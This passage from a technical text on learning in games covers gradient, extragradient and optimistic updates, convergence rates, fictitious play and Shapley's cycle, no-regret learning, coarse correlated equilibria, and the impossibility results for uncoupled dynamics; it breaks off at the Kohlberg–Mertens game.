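J. B. Rosen's 1965 condition is stricter. It requires the sum to be strictly negative whenever x and y differ, though it allows a positive weight for each player. This ensures that the game has only one equilibrium. If x and y were different equilibria, no player would gain by moving from x_i towards y_i or from y_i towards x_i, so v_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≤ 0 and v_i(y) · (x_i − y_i) ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities with the weights makes the sum in the definition nonnegative, which contradicts strictness. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, give these definitions and a third, which calls a game strongly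 monotone if the sum is at most −m‖x − y‖² for some m above 0.

The Cournot game is strongly monotone for any number of firms, because the sum is −Σ d_i² − (Σ d_i)² when firm i's output differs by d_i between two profiles. Two-player zero-sum games satisfy the weak condition with equality, because the two players' contributions to the sum cancel. In asymmetric matching pennies, the contributions cancel if player 1 has weight 2 and player 2 has weight 3. The coordination game is not monotone, because it has three isolated equilibria and the equilibria of a monotone game form a convex set.

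Suppose that each player takes a gradient step, x_i → x_i + η v_i(x), and then moves to the nearest point of the simplex if the step leaves it. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set is nonexpansive, so only the step itself matters. In a strongly monotone game where v = (v_1, v_2, …) stretches distances by at most L, one round multiplies the squared distance between two profiles by at most

1 − 2ηm + η²L².

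Simultaneous gradient steps are a contraction if the step size η is below 2m/L². In the Cournot game, a firm's best response differs from its current output by half its marginal profit, so moving a fraction α of the way to the best response is a gradient step with η = α/2.

In a zero-sum game m is 0, and the bound is above 1 for every step size.

### Looking ahead before moving

Take the simplest zero-sum game, in which player 1 chooses a number x to raise xy and player 2 chooses y to lower it. Simultaneous gradient steps give

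x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx.

This is the outward spiral of the eighth-step update in matching pennies. If we write the profile as the complex number z = x + iy, the step is z′ = (1 − iη)z. The update has eigenvalues 1 ± iη, each of size √(1 + η²), and damping only replaces η with αη.

The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, computes this step but doesn't keep it. The players evaluate their gradients at the look-ahead point ẑ = (1 − iη)z, return to z and move from there using the new gradients:

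z′ = z − iηẑ = (1 − η² − iη) z.

The look-ahead adds the term −η², which brings the real part below 1. The squared size of the factor is

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

which is below 1 exactly when η is below 1. It is smallest at η = 1/√2, where each round cuts the distance by about 13%.

Extragradient requires two gradient evaluations per round, one of them at a profile that the players don't intend to keep. People who learn only by playing would have to use every second round as a rehearsal. The optimistic gradient method, due to L. D. Popov in 1980, avoids this by reusing the previous round's gradient. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, write it in one line, which for payoffs instead of costs is

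x_{t+1} = x_t + 2η v(x_t) − η v(x_{t−1}).

Each player acts as if the gradient will change in the next round by as much as it did in the last. In the game xy, the eigenvalues μ solve μ² − (1 − 2iη)μ − iη = 0. For 0 < η ≤ 1/2, the larger one has squared modulus (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, which is below 1. The method converges for all positive η below 1/√3 (about 0.577).

The table shows the distance from the equilibrium in matching pennies under each of the three rules, starting from (0.6, 0.5) with η = 1/2, which matches the eighth-step update.

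| Round | Gradient step | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.195 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.044 | 0.040 |

The optimistic rule starts out like the plain one because it has no earlier gradient to compare with the current one. By round 8 it is ahead of extragradient, having used half as many gradient evaluations.

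Look-ahead updates can still move away from an equilibrium. If one player chooses x, the other chooses y, and both want to maximize xy, an extragradient step of size η multiplies equal deviations in x and y from the equilibrium (0, 0) by 1 + η + η², whereas a plain gradient step multiplies them by 1 + η.

### How fast the current profile converges

A last-iterate rate bounds how far the current profile is from equilibrium after T rounds. This distance is usually measured by the gap, which is the sum of all players' regrets. Golowich and colleagues proved that the optimistic method's gap is at most a constant times 1/√T in smooth monotone games with unconstrained strategies. "Smooth" means that L is finite and that the gradients' derivatives don't change too abruptly. They also showed that no better rate holds for optimistic updates or a wide class of similar methods.

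The game σxy shows where the limit comes from. Extragradient converges geometrically for every σ, but more slowly when σ is small. If play starts at distance 1 and σ = 1/(η√T), then after T rounds it has covered only about 40% of the way to equilibrium, and the gradients still have a size of about 0.6/(η√T). The worst game depends on T, so newer bounds can be slightly better for any fixed game. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, obtain an error that shrinks faster than 1/√T. Their bound covers monotone problems with constraints, and their method adjusts its step size without knowing L.

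A faster uniform rate requires anchoring as well as look-ahead. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove a rate of order 1/√T for gradient steps with anchoring alone, the same as for look-ahead alone. Combining the two gives order 1/T, the best possible for methods that use only gradients. Cai and Zheng (2023) achieved this for smooth monotone games with any number of players in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games*. Their rule adds the term (x₁ − x_t)/(t + 1), which pulls play towards the first profile, to both parts of the optimistic update.

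The constants in these bounds grow with the number of actions d. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reduces this dependence to a logarithm, with a gap of order (log d)/T. The result covers zero-sum polymatrix games, in which each player plays a two-player game against every neighbour in a network and all payoffs add up to zero. The method starts from optimistic multiplicative weights, a logit response to the sum of all past payoffs with the latest round counted twice. Each player plays the average of the strategies this rule has proposed so far. Since payoffs are linear in the opponents' strategies, the player can work out by subtraction the payoffs that would have resulted if everyone had played the rule's proposals.

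Some methods also converge at a geometric rate, meaning the error falls by a fixed factor per round, but the factor depends on the game. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves such a rate for two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Its update rule looks ahead with a very large step, almost to a best response, and then moves with a small one. The paper leaves open whether a geometric rate can depend only on the number of actions. Optimistic multiplicative weights also converges geometrically in these games, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that it can be arbitrarily slow, depending on the game.

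Harmonic games are the widest class with a geometric convergence rate, and some of them are not monotone. In a harmonic game, each action has a positive weight such that, at every pure profile, the weighted gains and losses from all single-player switches add up to zero. Equal weights work in matching pennies, because one player's switch gains 2 and the other's loses 2. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove geometric convergence for a family of optimistic and extragradient rules, including optimistic multiplicative weights, under a mild condition on the game. A game may have several equilibria, and the starting point determines which one play reaches. In polymatrix harmonic games, play without the optimistic term moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate.

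All these rates assume that players learn the expected payoff of every action. If they see only the payoff of the action they played, convergence is slower. Up to logarithmic factors, Cai and colleagues reach order T^(−1/5) in zero-sum polymatrix games, and *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves this to T^(−1/4) for two-player zero-sum games over general convex sets. If players also see the opponent's action, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives order √(d/T) for zero-sum games with d actions per player, which is optimal up to logarithms. Ignoring constants, logarithms and d, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 100,000 rounds at the first rate, 10,000 at the second and 100 at the third.

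## Averaging past play

Look-ahead updates bring the current profile to an equilibrium. An older method lets the players keep switching actions and tracks the average of their past play. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the others' average play so far, as if that average were a fixed mixed strategy. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, trace the method to George Brown, who proposed it in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. Economists later adopted it as a model of learning.

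### A best-response update with a shrinking step

Let x̄_t be the average profile after t rounds, which records how often each player has chosen each action. Let b_t be a profile of pure best responses to x̄_t. The players choose b_t in round t + 1, and the new average is

x̄_{t+1} = (t x̄_t + b_t)/(t + 1) = (1 − 1/(t + 1)) x̄_t + (1/(t + 1)) b_t.

This is the damped best-response update with step α = 1/(t + 1). With a fixed step, the exact best-response rule keeps overshooting. Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017), in *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, proved that every start except the equilibrium then leads to a ring around it. When the step is small, the distance from the equilibrium to the ring's outer edge is proportional to the square root of the step size. A shrinking step lets the ring shrink toward the equilibrium, but the steps must not shrink too fast.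 With steps of 1/(t + 1)², the first profile would always keep more than half its weight. The steps 1/(t + 1) add up to infinity, so they can carry the average any distance.

Suppose both players in matching pennies start with heads, and each repeats their last action when indifferent. The gap is the sum of the two players' regrets at the average profile.

| Rounds | Actions in these rounds | Average (p, q) after the last of them | Gap |
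|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads, heads | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 |
| 2–3 | heads, tails | (1.00, 0.33) | 1.33 |
| 4–7 | tails, tails | (0.43, 0.14) | 0.86 |
| 8–13 | tails, heads | (0.23, 0.54) | 0.62 |
| 14–21 | heads, heads | (0.52, 0.71) | 0.48 |
| 22–31 | heads, tails | (0.68, 0.48) | 0.39 |

The average converges, but the actions keep visiting the four corners in the same order as under repeated best responses, and in every round the loser could gain 2 by switching. The runs between switches have lengths 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, so t rounds contain about √t switches. The product of t and the gap rises by 2 at each switch and otherwise stays constant, so the gap is about 2/√t, or 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

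### Zero-sum games

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average profile approaches the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, from any start and however the players break ties. The reason is easiest to see in continuous time, where the average moves smoothly towards the current best responses. Suppose player 1 is currently choosing action i and player 2 action j, and let A_ij be player 1's payoff from this pair. Let M be the most player 1 could earn against player 2's average, m the least player 1's average could earn against any action of player 2, and M − m the gap. On the time scale τ = ln t, M changes at the rate A_ij − M, because player 2's average moves towards j, and m changes at the rate A_ij − m, because player 1's average moves towards i. The payoff A_ij cancels, so the gap falls at a rate equal to its own size and is proportional to e^(−τ) = 1/t.

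When the game is played in separate rounds, the cancellation is exact only while both players repeat their actions. The slowdown comes entirely from rounds in which a player switches actions, which is why the gap in matching pennies is of order 1/√t instead of 1/t.

If a player has many equilibrium strategies, the average of their past play may never converge to any one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example in which player 1 earns 1 if the players' coins match and 0 if they differ, but player 2 can also opt out, in which case player 1 earns 1/4. In equilibrium, player 2 always opts out, and player 1 may choose heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

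Suppose player 1's average lies inside this interval and player 1 is choosing heads. Player 2 opts out, which gives player 1 the same payoff for heads as for tails, so player 1 has no reason to change and the average rises past 3/4. Player 2 then responds with tails for a few rounds, until tails becomes the better choice for player 1. The average falls through the whole interval, and once it passes 1/4 the process reverses. Each crossing roughly triples the number of rounds played, so the swings take longer and longer but do not narrow. Moon proved that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this when player 1's equilibria fill a region of the simplex, all of them use every action, and player 1's average starts outside that region.

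### Potential games and games with two actions

Fictitious play also converges in potential games, as Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996. We extend the potential Ψ to mixed profiles by taking its expected value, and let G_t be the sum of the players' regrets at x̄_t. When every player's average moves a fraction α towards a best response, Ψ rises by αG_t, with an error of at most Cα² because the players move together, where C depends on the game. In fictitious play α = 1/(t + 1), so the errors have a finite sum. Since Ψ is bounded, the sum of G_t/(t + 1) over all rounds is also finite. It follows that G_t tends to 0. Otherwise, for some ε > 0, G_t would exceed 2ε infinitely often. Each time, it would stay above ε for a number of rounds proportional to t, because the average moves more slowly as t grows, and this would add at least a fixed amount to the sum.

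Convergence of the averages may mean little for the players' payoffs. Suppose two drivers start on opposite sides of the road, and each best-responds to the other's past play, repeating their own last action in a tie. They then choose opposite sides in every round. Their averages converge to the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2), where each would earn 1/2 per round on average, but both earn 0 in every round.

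The proof also allows very slow convergence. If G_t stayed above ε until round T, the sum would be about ε ln T, so the proof guarantees an ε-equilibrium only within e^(K/ε) rounds, where K depends on the game. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show that such delays occur in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*. They construct potential games with n players and two actions each in which fictitious play needs 2^(c·2^n) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach a 1/2^n-equilibrium.

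Ulrich Berger proved in 2005 that fictitious play converges when one player has two actions and the other has any number, unless the payoffs have exceptional ties. When there are ties, convergence can depend on how they are broken. Moon recounts that Miyasawa proved convergence for two actions each under a particular tie-breaking rule in 1961, and that Monderer and Sela found games of this size in 1996 where play fails to converge under another rule. Sparrow and colleagues list two further classes where play converges: games that reduce to a single profile when dominated actions are repeatedly removed, and several kinds of supermodular games.

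### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof implies only that the gap in a zero-sum game where the players have m and n actions is of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) or smaller. With ten actions each, this bound is t^(−1/18), so reaching a gap of 0.1 could take 10^18 rounds, ignoring constants. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap always shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), the rate in matching pennies.

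*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the version of the conjecture that allows arbitrary tie-breaking. In its game, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choose the same one of n actions, and 0 otherwise. With suitably chosen tie-breaks, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). When n = 3, player 1 repeats action 3 while player 2 evens out its counts of actions 1 and 2. Both then play a slow run of the two-action game on actions 1 and 2 until player 1 has used all three equally often, and the process repeats. Each two-action run adds to the total delay.

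These runs need a specially chosen tie-break at many steps. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that a fixed order of preference among tied actions restores the rate t^(−1/2) for the same game. But a fixed tie-breaking rule does not save the conjecture in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a while, then moves to the next, and the links undo most of the progress. The kth stay lasts a number of rounds proportional to k², and during it the product of t and the gap grows by an amount proportional to k. After k stays, t is of order k³ and the product is of order k², so the gap is of order 1/k, which is t^(−1/3).

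Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 holds for every zero-sum game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, again without ties after the first round, whose gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). Twenty actions give t^(−1/4) and 76 give t^(−1/8). At the second rate, shrinking the gap tenfold takes 10^8 times as many rounds. Each game contains the previous one, together with an action that ends a long run of it and a set of actions that restore its relative scores so that another run can begin. They checked the construction with the proof assistant Lean.

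Karlin's rate does hold in some games. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors, when both players start with the same strategy. Nobody has yet characterised all the games in which it holds, or established whether convergence in games with n actions can be as slow as t^(−c/n), for some constant c, without specially chosen tie-breaks.

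### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a game in which the averages themselves cycle forever. Each player has three actions. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2's action, and player 2 earns 1 for choosing the action numbered one higher than player 1's, with action 1 counting as one higher than action 3. All other payoffs are 0.

| Shapley's game | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 |
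|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3. Under fictitious play, player 1 copies player 2's most frequent past action, and player 2 chooses the action one ahead of player 1's most frequent one. Suppose play starts at (1, 2) and indifferent players again repeat their last action.

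| Rounds | Profile | Who earns 1 | Who switches next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | player 2 | player 1, to 2 |
| 2–3 | (2, 2) | player 1 | player 2, to 3 |
| 4–7 | (2, 3) | player 2 | player 1, to 3 |
| 8–14 | (3, 3) | player 1 | player 2, to 1 |
| 15–26 | (3, 1) | player 2 | player 1, to 1 |
| 27–45 | (1, 1) | player 1 | player 2, to 2 |
| 46–74 | (1, 2) | player 2 | player 1, to 2 |

In rounds 8 to 14, both players choose action 3. Player 2 loses every time but does not switch, because player 1 chose action 2 six times earlier, and action 3 is the best response to action 2. After round 14, player 1 has chosen action 3 seven times, so player 2 switches to action 1. Now player 1 loses every time, but player 2 has chosen action 3 eleven times, so player 1 does not switch until player 2 has chosen action 1 twelve times.

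The losing player switches only when the opponent's new action outweighs the earlier record, and that record keeps growing, so the stages get longer. Their lengths begin 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66, and the ratio between successive lengths approaches 1.466, the solution of λ³ = λ² + 1. The latest stage's share of all rounds so far therefore approaches 32%, which is enough to keep the averages swinging. Whenever player 2 switches, player 1's average is close to 41%, 41% and 19% in some order, and player 1's regret at the average profile is about 0.22. In matching pennies, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so the latest run is a shrinking share of the record and the averages settle.

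Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, generalize this contrast. In two-player games with an equilibrium where both players use all their actions, the averages converge when play follows a stable cycle of four profiles, but not when it repeats a longer one. They interpret Berger's theorem the same way, since almost every path in his games ends at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle of four profiles.

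Biggar and Papadimitriou's main result is a polynomial-time test for whether a given cycle is stable, meaning that play from all nearby starts also follows it. One turn of the cycle changes the players' accumulated payoffs by a linear map, and the eigenvalues of that map determine whether the cycle is stable. A cycle is stable if every switch that leaves it would lower the payoff of the player who makes it. Shapley's six profiles meet this condition once the payoffs in the three profiles outside the cycle are slightly below 0. They also prove that a cycle is stable under continuous-time best responses exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, in which an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the player's average.

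Other payoffs can produce irregular play. Sparrow and colleagues vary Shapley's game with a parameter β, which is 0 in the original. When β is below 0.618, the players typically end up in Shapley's cycle. Between 0.618 and 0.915 they switch actions chaotically, and above 0.915 they typically follow a different six-step cycle. At the boundary near 0.618, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the averages converge, but the order of the actions never becomes regular.

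### No-regret learning

The drivers who always choose opposite sides would each have earned 1/2 per round by keeping left throughout. A player's hindsight regret after T rounds is the amount per round by which the best single action would have beaten the player's actual payoff, against the same play by the others:

(1/T) · [max_a Σ_t u_i(a, x_{−i,t}) − Σ_t u_i(x_t)].

The regret used so far measures a possible gain at one profile, while hindsight regret measures it over a whole history of play. A no-regret rule ensures that hindsight regret shrinks to 0 or below, whatever the other players do. Fictitious play is not a no-regret rule, because the drivers' hindsight regret stays close to 1/2 under it.

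The best-known no-regret rule is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its latest payoff and then rescales:

x_{i,t+1}(a) = x_{i,t}(a) exp(η u_i(a, x_{−i,t})) / Σ_b x_{i,t}(b) exp(η u_i(b, x_{−i,t})).

From an even start, this equals the logit response to the sum of all past payoffs, with the step η as λ. Fictitious play is the limit as η grows. If a player has n actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Anagnostides and colleagues' general bound on hindsight regret becomes

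(ln n)/(ηT) + η.

A step proportional to 1/√T makes both terms small. With a fixed step, the guarantee never falls below η.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low hindsight regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Let v be player 1's average payoff per round, and suppose the players' hindsight regrets are at most ε₁ and ε₂. Because payoffs are linear, player 1 can earn at most v + ε₁ against player 2's average strategy, and player 2 can earn at most −v + ε₂ against player 1's. The gap at the average profile is the sum of these two best payoffs, so it is at most ε₁ + ε₂. With two actions, η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the gap is at most about 0.034.

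The current profile still moves away from the equilibrium. In matching pennies with η = 1, players who start at (0.6, 0.5) spiral outwards, and after ten rounds player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.99. The average profile over those ten rounds is (0.54, 0.61).

*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, by Bailey and Piliouras, describes this contrast exactly for a related rule, in which each player chooses the strategy closest to η times the vector of total past payoffs. They study zero-sum games with two actions each in which both players mix in the only equilibrium. If play starts anywhere else, then from some round on, at least one player uses a pure strategy in every round. Yet for every fixed step size η, the average profile converges to the equilibrium itself, not just to a neighbourhood of it. The total payoffs circle the equilibrium, moving a fixed distance further out with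 each turn, and the number of rounds in a turn is proportional to their distance from the equilibrium. So T rounds contain on the order of √T turns, and hindsight regret is of order 1/√T. The same counting applies to fictitious play in matching pennies.

### Chaos in a congestion game

The average of past play can converge to an equilibrium even when the current profile moves chaotically. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018) studies two drivers who each choose between two roads, where a road's cost is proportional to the number of drivers on it. If road 1 costs 8 per driver using it and road 2 costs 7, then in the mixed equilibrium each driver takes road 1 with probability 0.4 and has an expected cost of 11.2.

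If both use multiplicative weights and start with the same probability x of taking road 1, they always share the same probability, and it follows

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))),

where b = 0.4 and a = 15η. The slope at b is 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium repels when a is above 2/(b(1 − b)), about 8.3. At a = 14, a start at 0.41 leads to 0.38, 0.46, 0.28, 0.68 and 0.04, and play approaches a cycle of four probabilities, about 0.71, 0.03, 0.85 and 0.01. Their average is 0.4.

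The average of x over all rounds converges to b for every a and every start strictly between 0 and 1. The update adds a(x − b) to the logarithm of (1 − x)/x each round. Play soon enters an interval that excludes 0 and 1 and stays there, so this logarithm is bounded. The sum of the deviations x − b is therefore bounded too, so the average deviation shrinks to 0.

With equal road costs, b is 1/2. If all drivers start with the same probability, that probability either converges to 1/2 or, for a above 8, approaches a cycle that alternates between two values. With unequal costs, a large enough a makes the map chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, which means that there is an uncountable set of starting probabilities for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

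In the cycle of four, both drivers tend to choose the same road in the same round, and each has an average cost of about 13.4. Taking either road in every round would have cost 11.2 against the same opponent. Each driver's hindsight regret is therefore about 2.2 per round, even though the average strategies are at the Nash equilibrium, because the step is far too large for multiplicative weights to keep regret small.

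### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In general games, if every player has low hindsight regret, their joint record of play, rather than their separate averages, is guaranteed to be approximately a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over pure profiles such that no player would earn more on average by committing in advance to one action while the others' actions still followed the distribution. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the distribution may also correlate the players' actions. For example, two drivers who watch the same coin and go left together or right together are in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each earns 1, while a driver who committed to one side as the other kept following the coin would earn 1/2 on average.

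By definition, if every player's average hindsight regret is at most ε, their joint record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium within an error of ε. Anagnostides and colleagues note that rules whose total regret over T rounds grows like √T get there in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The record may keep moving within the set of such equilibria without converging to one.

In Shapley's game, the distribution that puts probability 1/6 on each profile of the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each player earns 1/2 and any fixed action would earn 1/3. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, proved that continuous-time fictitious play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every two-player game. The drivers who always choose opposite sides show that the result does not extend to separate rounds. Ostrovski and van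 Strien also found that players often earn more from fictitious play than from the Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's cycle, one of the players wins each round, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. Player 1's running average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

Averaging each player's strategy separately discards the correlation, so the two drivers with the coin would each earn only 1/2 if they played their average strategies independently. In a two-player zero-sum game, the separate averages still form a Nash equilibrium, because the argument about v applies to any coarse correlated equilibrium.

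A coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that no sensible player would choose. Suppose the drivers may also stop in the road. A driver who stops earns 0 if the other also stops and −1 otherwise, and a driver who keeps moving earns 0.1 if the other stops. Stopping is worse than keeping left whatever the other driver does. But if both drivers go left, go right or stop together, with probability 1/3 each, each earns 2/3 on average. Committing to the left would earn only about 0.37, and always stopping would earn −2/3. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although both drivers stop a third of the time.

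## Can any update rule converge in every game?

The rules examined so far reach a Nash equilibrium in some classes of games and fail to reach one in others. Two theorems limit what any better rule could achieve. The first concerns players who know only their own payoffs, and the second applies even when the rule's designer knows the whole game.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

If a game has a single equilibrium, players can converge to it from any start by each moving a tenth of the remaining way to their equilibrium strategy in every round. But they must already know the equilibrium, which depends on everyone's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if each player's revision depends only on the current profile and that player's own payoffs. Best responses, Nash's map, the logit map and gradient steps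 are all uncoupled.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. One of their examples is a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns a_i for playing heads against tails, 1 for playing tails against heads, and 0 for a match, where each a_i is close to 1.

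Three players with two actions cannot all differ from one another, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If one player used a pure strategy in equilibrium, the player who wants to differ from them would also use one, and so on around the ring. Every player therefore mixes in equilibrium and is indifferent between the two actions. Player 1 is indifferent when player 2 chooses heads with probability a₁/(1 + a₁). In the same way, player 3's payoffs determine player 1's equilibrium strategy, but player 1 does not know those payoffs.

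Now let a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1, so that everyone chooses heads with probability 1/2 in equilibrium. Suppose players 2 and 3 are at 1/2 and player 1 is at some nearby probability y. If a₃ were y/(1 − y), this profile would be the equilibrium, and a rule that keeps equilibria fixed would leave player 1 at y. An uncoupled rule for player 1 takes no account of a₃, so it must also leave player 1 at y when a₃ is 1. Varying a₂ in the same way shows that player 1 does not react to player 3 either, as long as player 2 stays at 1/2. The Jacobian at the equilibrium is therefore

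| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **next x₁** | 1 | c | 0 |
| **next x₂** | 0 | 1 | d |
| **next x₃** | e | 0 | 1 |

for some numbers c, d and e. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is 3, so they cannot all be smaller than 1 in size. More exactly, they are 1 plus the three cube roots of cde. These roots point in directions 120 degrees apart, so unless cde is 0, at least one has a positive real part and the equilibrium does not attract. Under Nash's map, c, d and e are all −1/2, the largest eigenvalues have size 1.32, and small deviations grow by about a third in each round.

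Hart and Mas-Colell work in continuous time, where the diagonal entries are 0 instead of 1 and convergence would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. They assume that the rule converges at a geometric rate near the equilibrium. This assumption excludes borderline cases with cde = 0, where the Jacobian test is inconclusive, as it was for Nash's map in the prisoner's dilemma.

The proof assumes nothing about the players' motives, so rules that ignore payoff improvements also fail. It uses only games whose payoffs are close to Jordan's, so knowing one another's payoffs approximately would not help the players. In some games, uncoupled rules can do much worse than circle an equilibrium. In *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, Viossat (2012) constructed games with a unique equilibrium in which continuous-time best responses, from almost every starting point, eliminate every action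 that the equilibrium uses. This happens throughout an open set of games with six actions per player.

Uncoupled rules do converge in zero-sum games and potential games, where knowing the type of game tells a player something about the others' payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, one player's payoffs determine the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game. They suggest, half seriously, a conservation law under which coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the rule.

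### Memory and random search

An uncoupled rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using more than the current profile. Suppose each player in Jordan's game raises the probability of heads by 0.05 times the payoff advantage of heads. The largest eigenvalues have size 1.05, so play moves away from the equilibrium. Now suppose each player calculates that advantage against a forecast of the next player's strategy, which extends that player's latest change eight rounds ahead. The rule is still smooth and uncoupled, but the largest eigenvalue has size 0.96, so play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. At this step size, forecasting one round ahead, as the optimistic update does, is not enough for convergence.

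*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) concludes that the barrier comes from combining uncoupled play with a rule of standard order, one without extra internal state. If a game is made up of two-player games and has an isolated equilibrium in which everyone uses every action, some rule with extra state converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. No single rule of this kind converges in every game. In Jordan's game, for example, doubling the payoffs makes the eight-round forecast overreact, and play moves away from the equilibrium again.

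Uncoupled players who react only to the last round cannot be sure of reaching a pure equilibrium whenever one exists, even if they randomise, but those who remember two rounds can. This is a 2006 result by Hart and Mas-Colell, recounted in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026). The following game shows why one round is not enough.

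| One pure equilibrium | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (3, 3). At every other profile, exactly one player is best-responding, and that player must repeat their action. At (3, 1), for example, player 2 is best-responding. Player 2 does not know player 1's payoffs, which might make (3, 1) the only pure equilibrium, so player 2 must repeat action 1. Only player 1 can move from (3, 1) or (3, 2), and only player 2 can move from (1, 3) or (2, 3). Play can therefore never enter (3, 3), since that would always require the best-responding player to move.

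With two rounds of memory, each player can repeat their action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response, and otherwise pick an action at random. Once players play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they repeat it forever. From any history, there is a positive chance that they play one twice in a row within three rounds, so they eventually do with probability 1.

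Random experimentation also brings play close to equilibrium in games without a pure equilibrium. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong list several such procedures, including regret testing and learning by trial and error, which work even if players never see one another's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell note that under rules of this type, play is near an equilibrium most of the time but leaves it infinitely often. Yakov Babichenko proved that if players see only their own payoffs, no single rule can reach pure equilibria in almost all games that have them, although such players can reach approximate equilibria.

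### A game whose equilibria form a loop

The other theorem drops the restriction on what players know. It rests on a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| Kohlberg–Mertens game | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Player 1: 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

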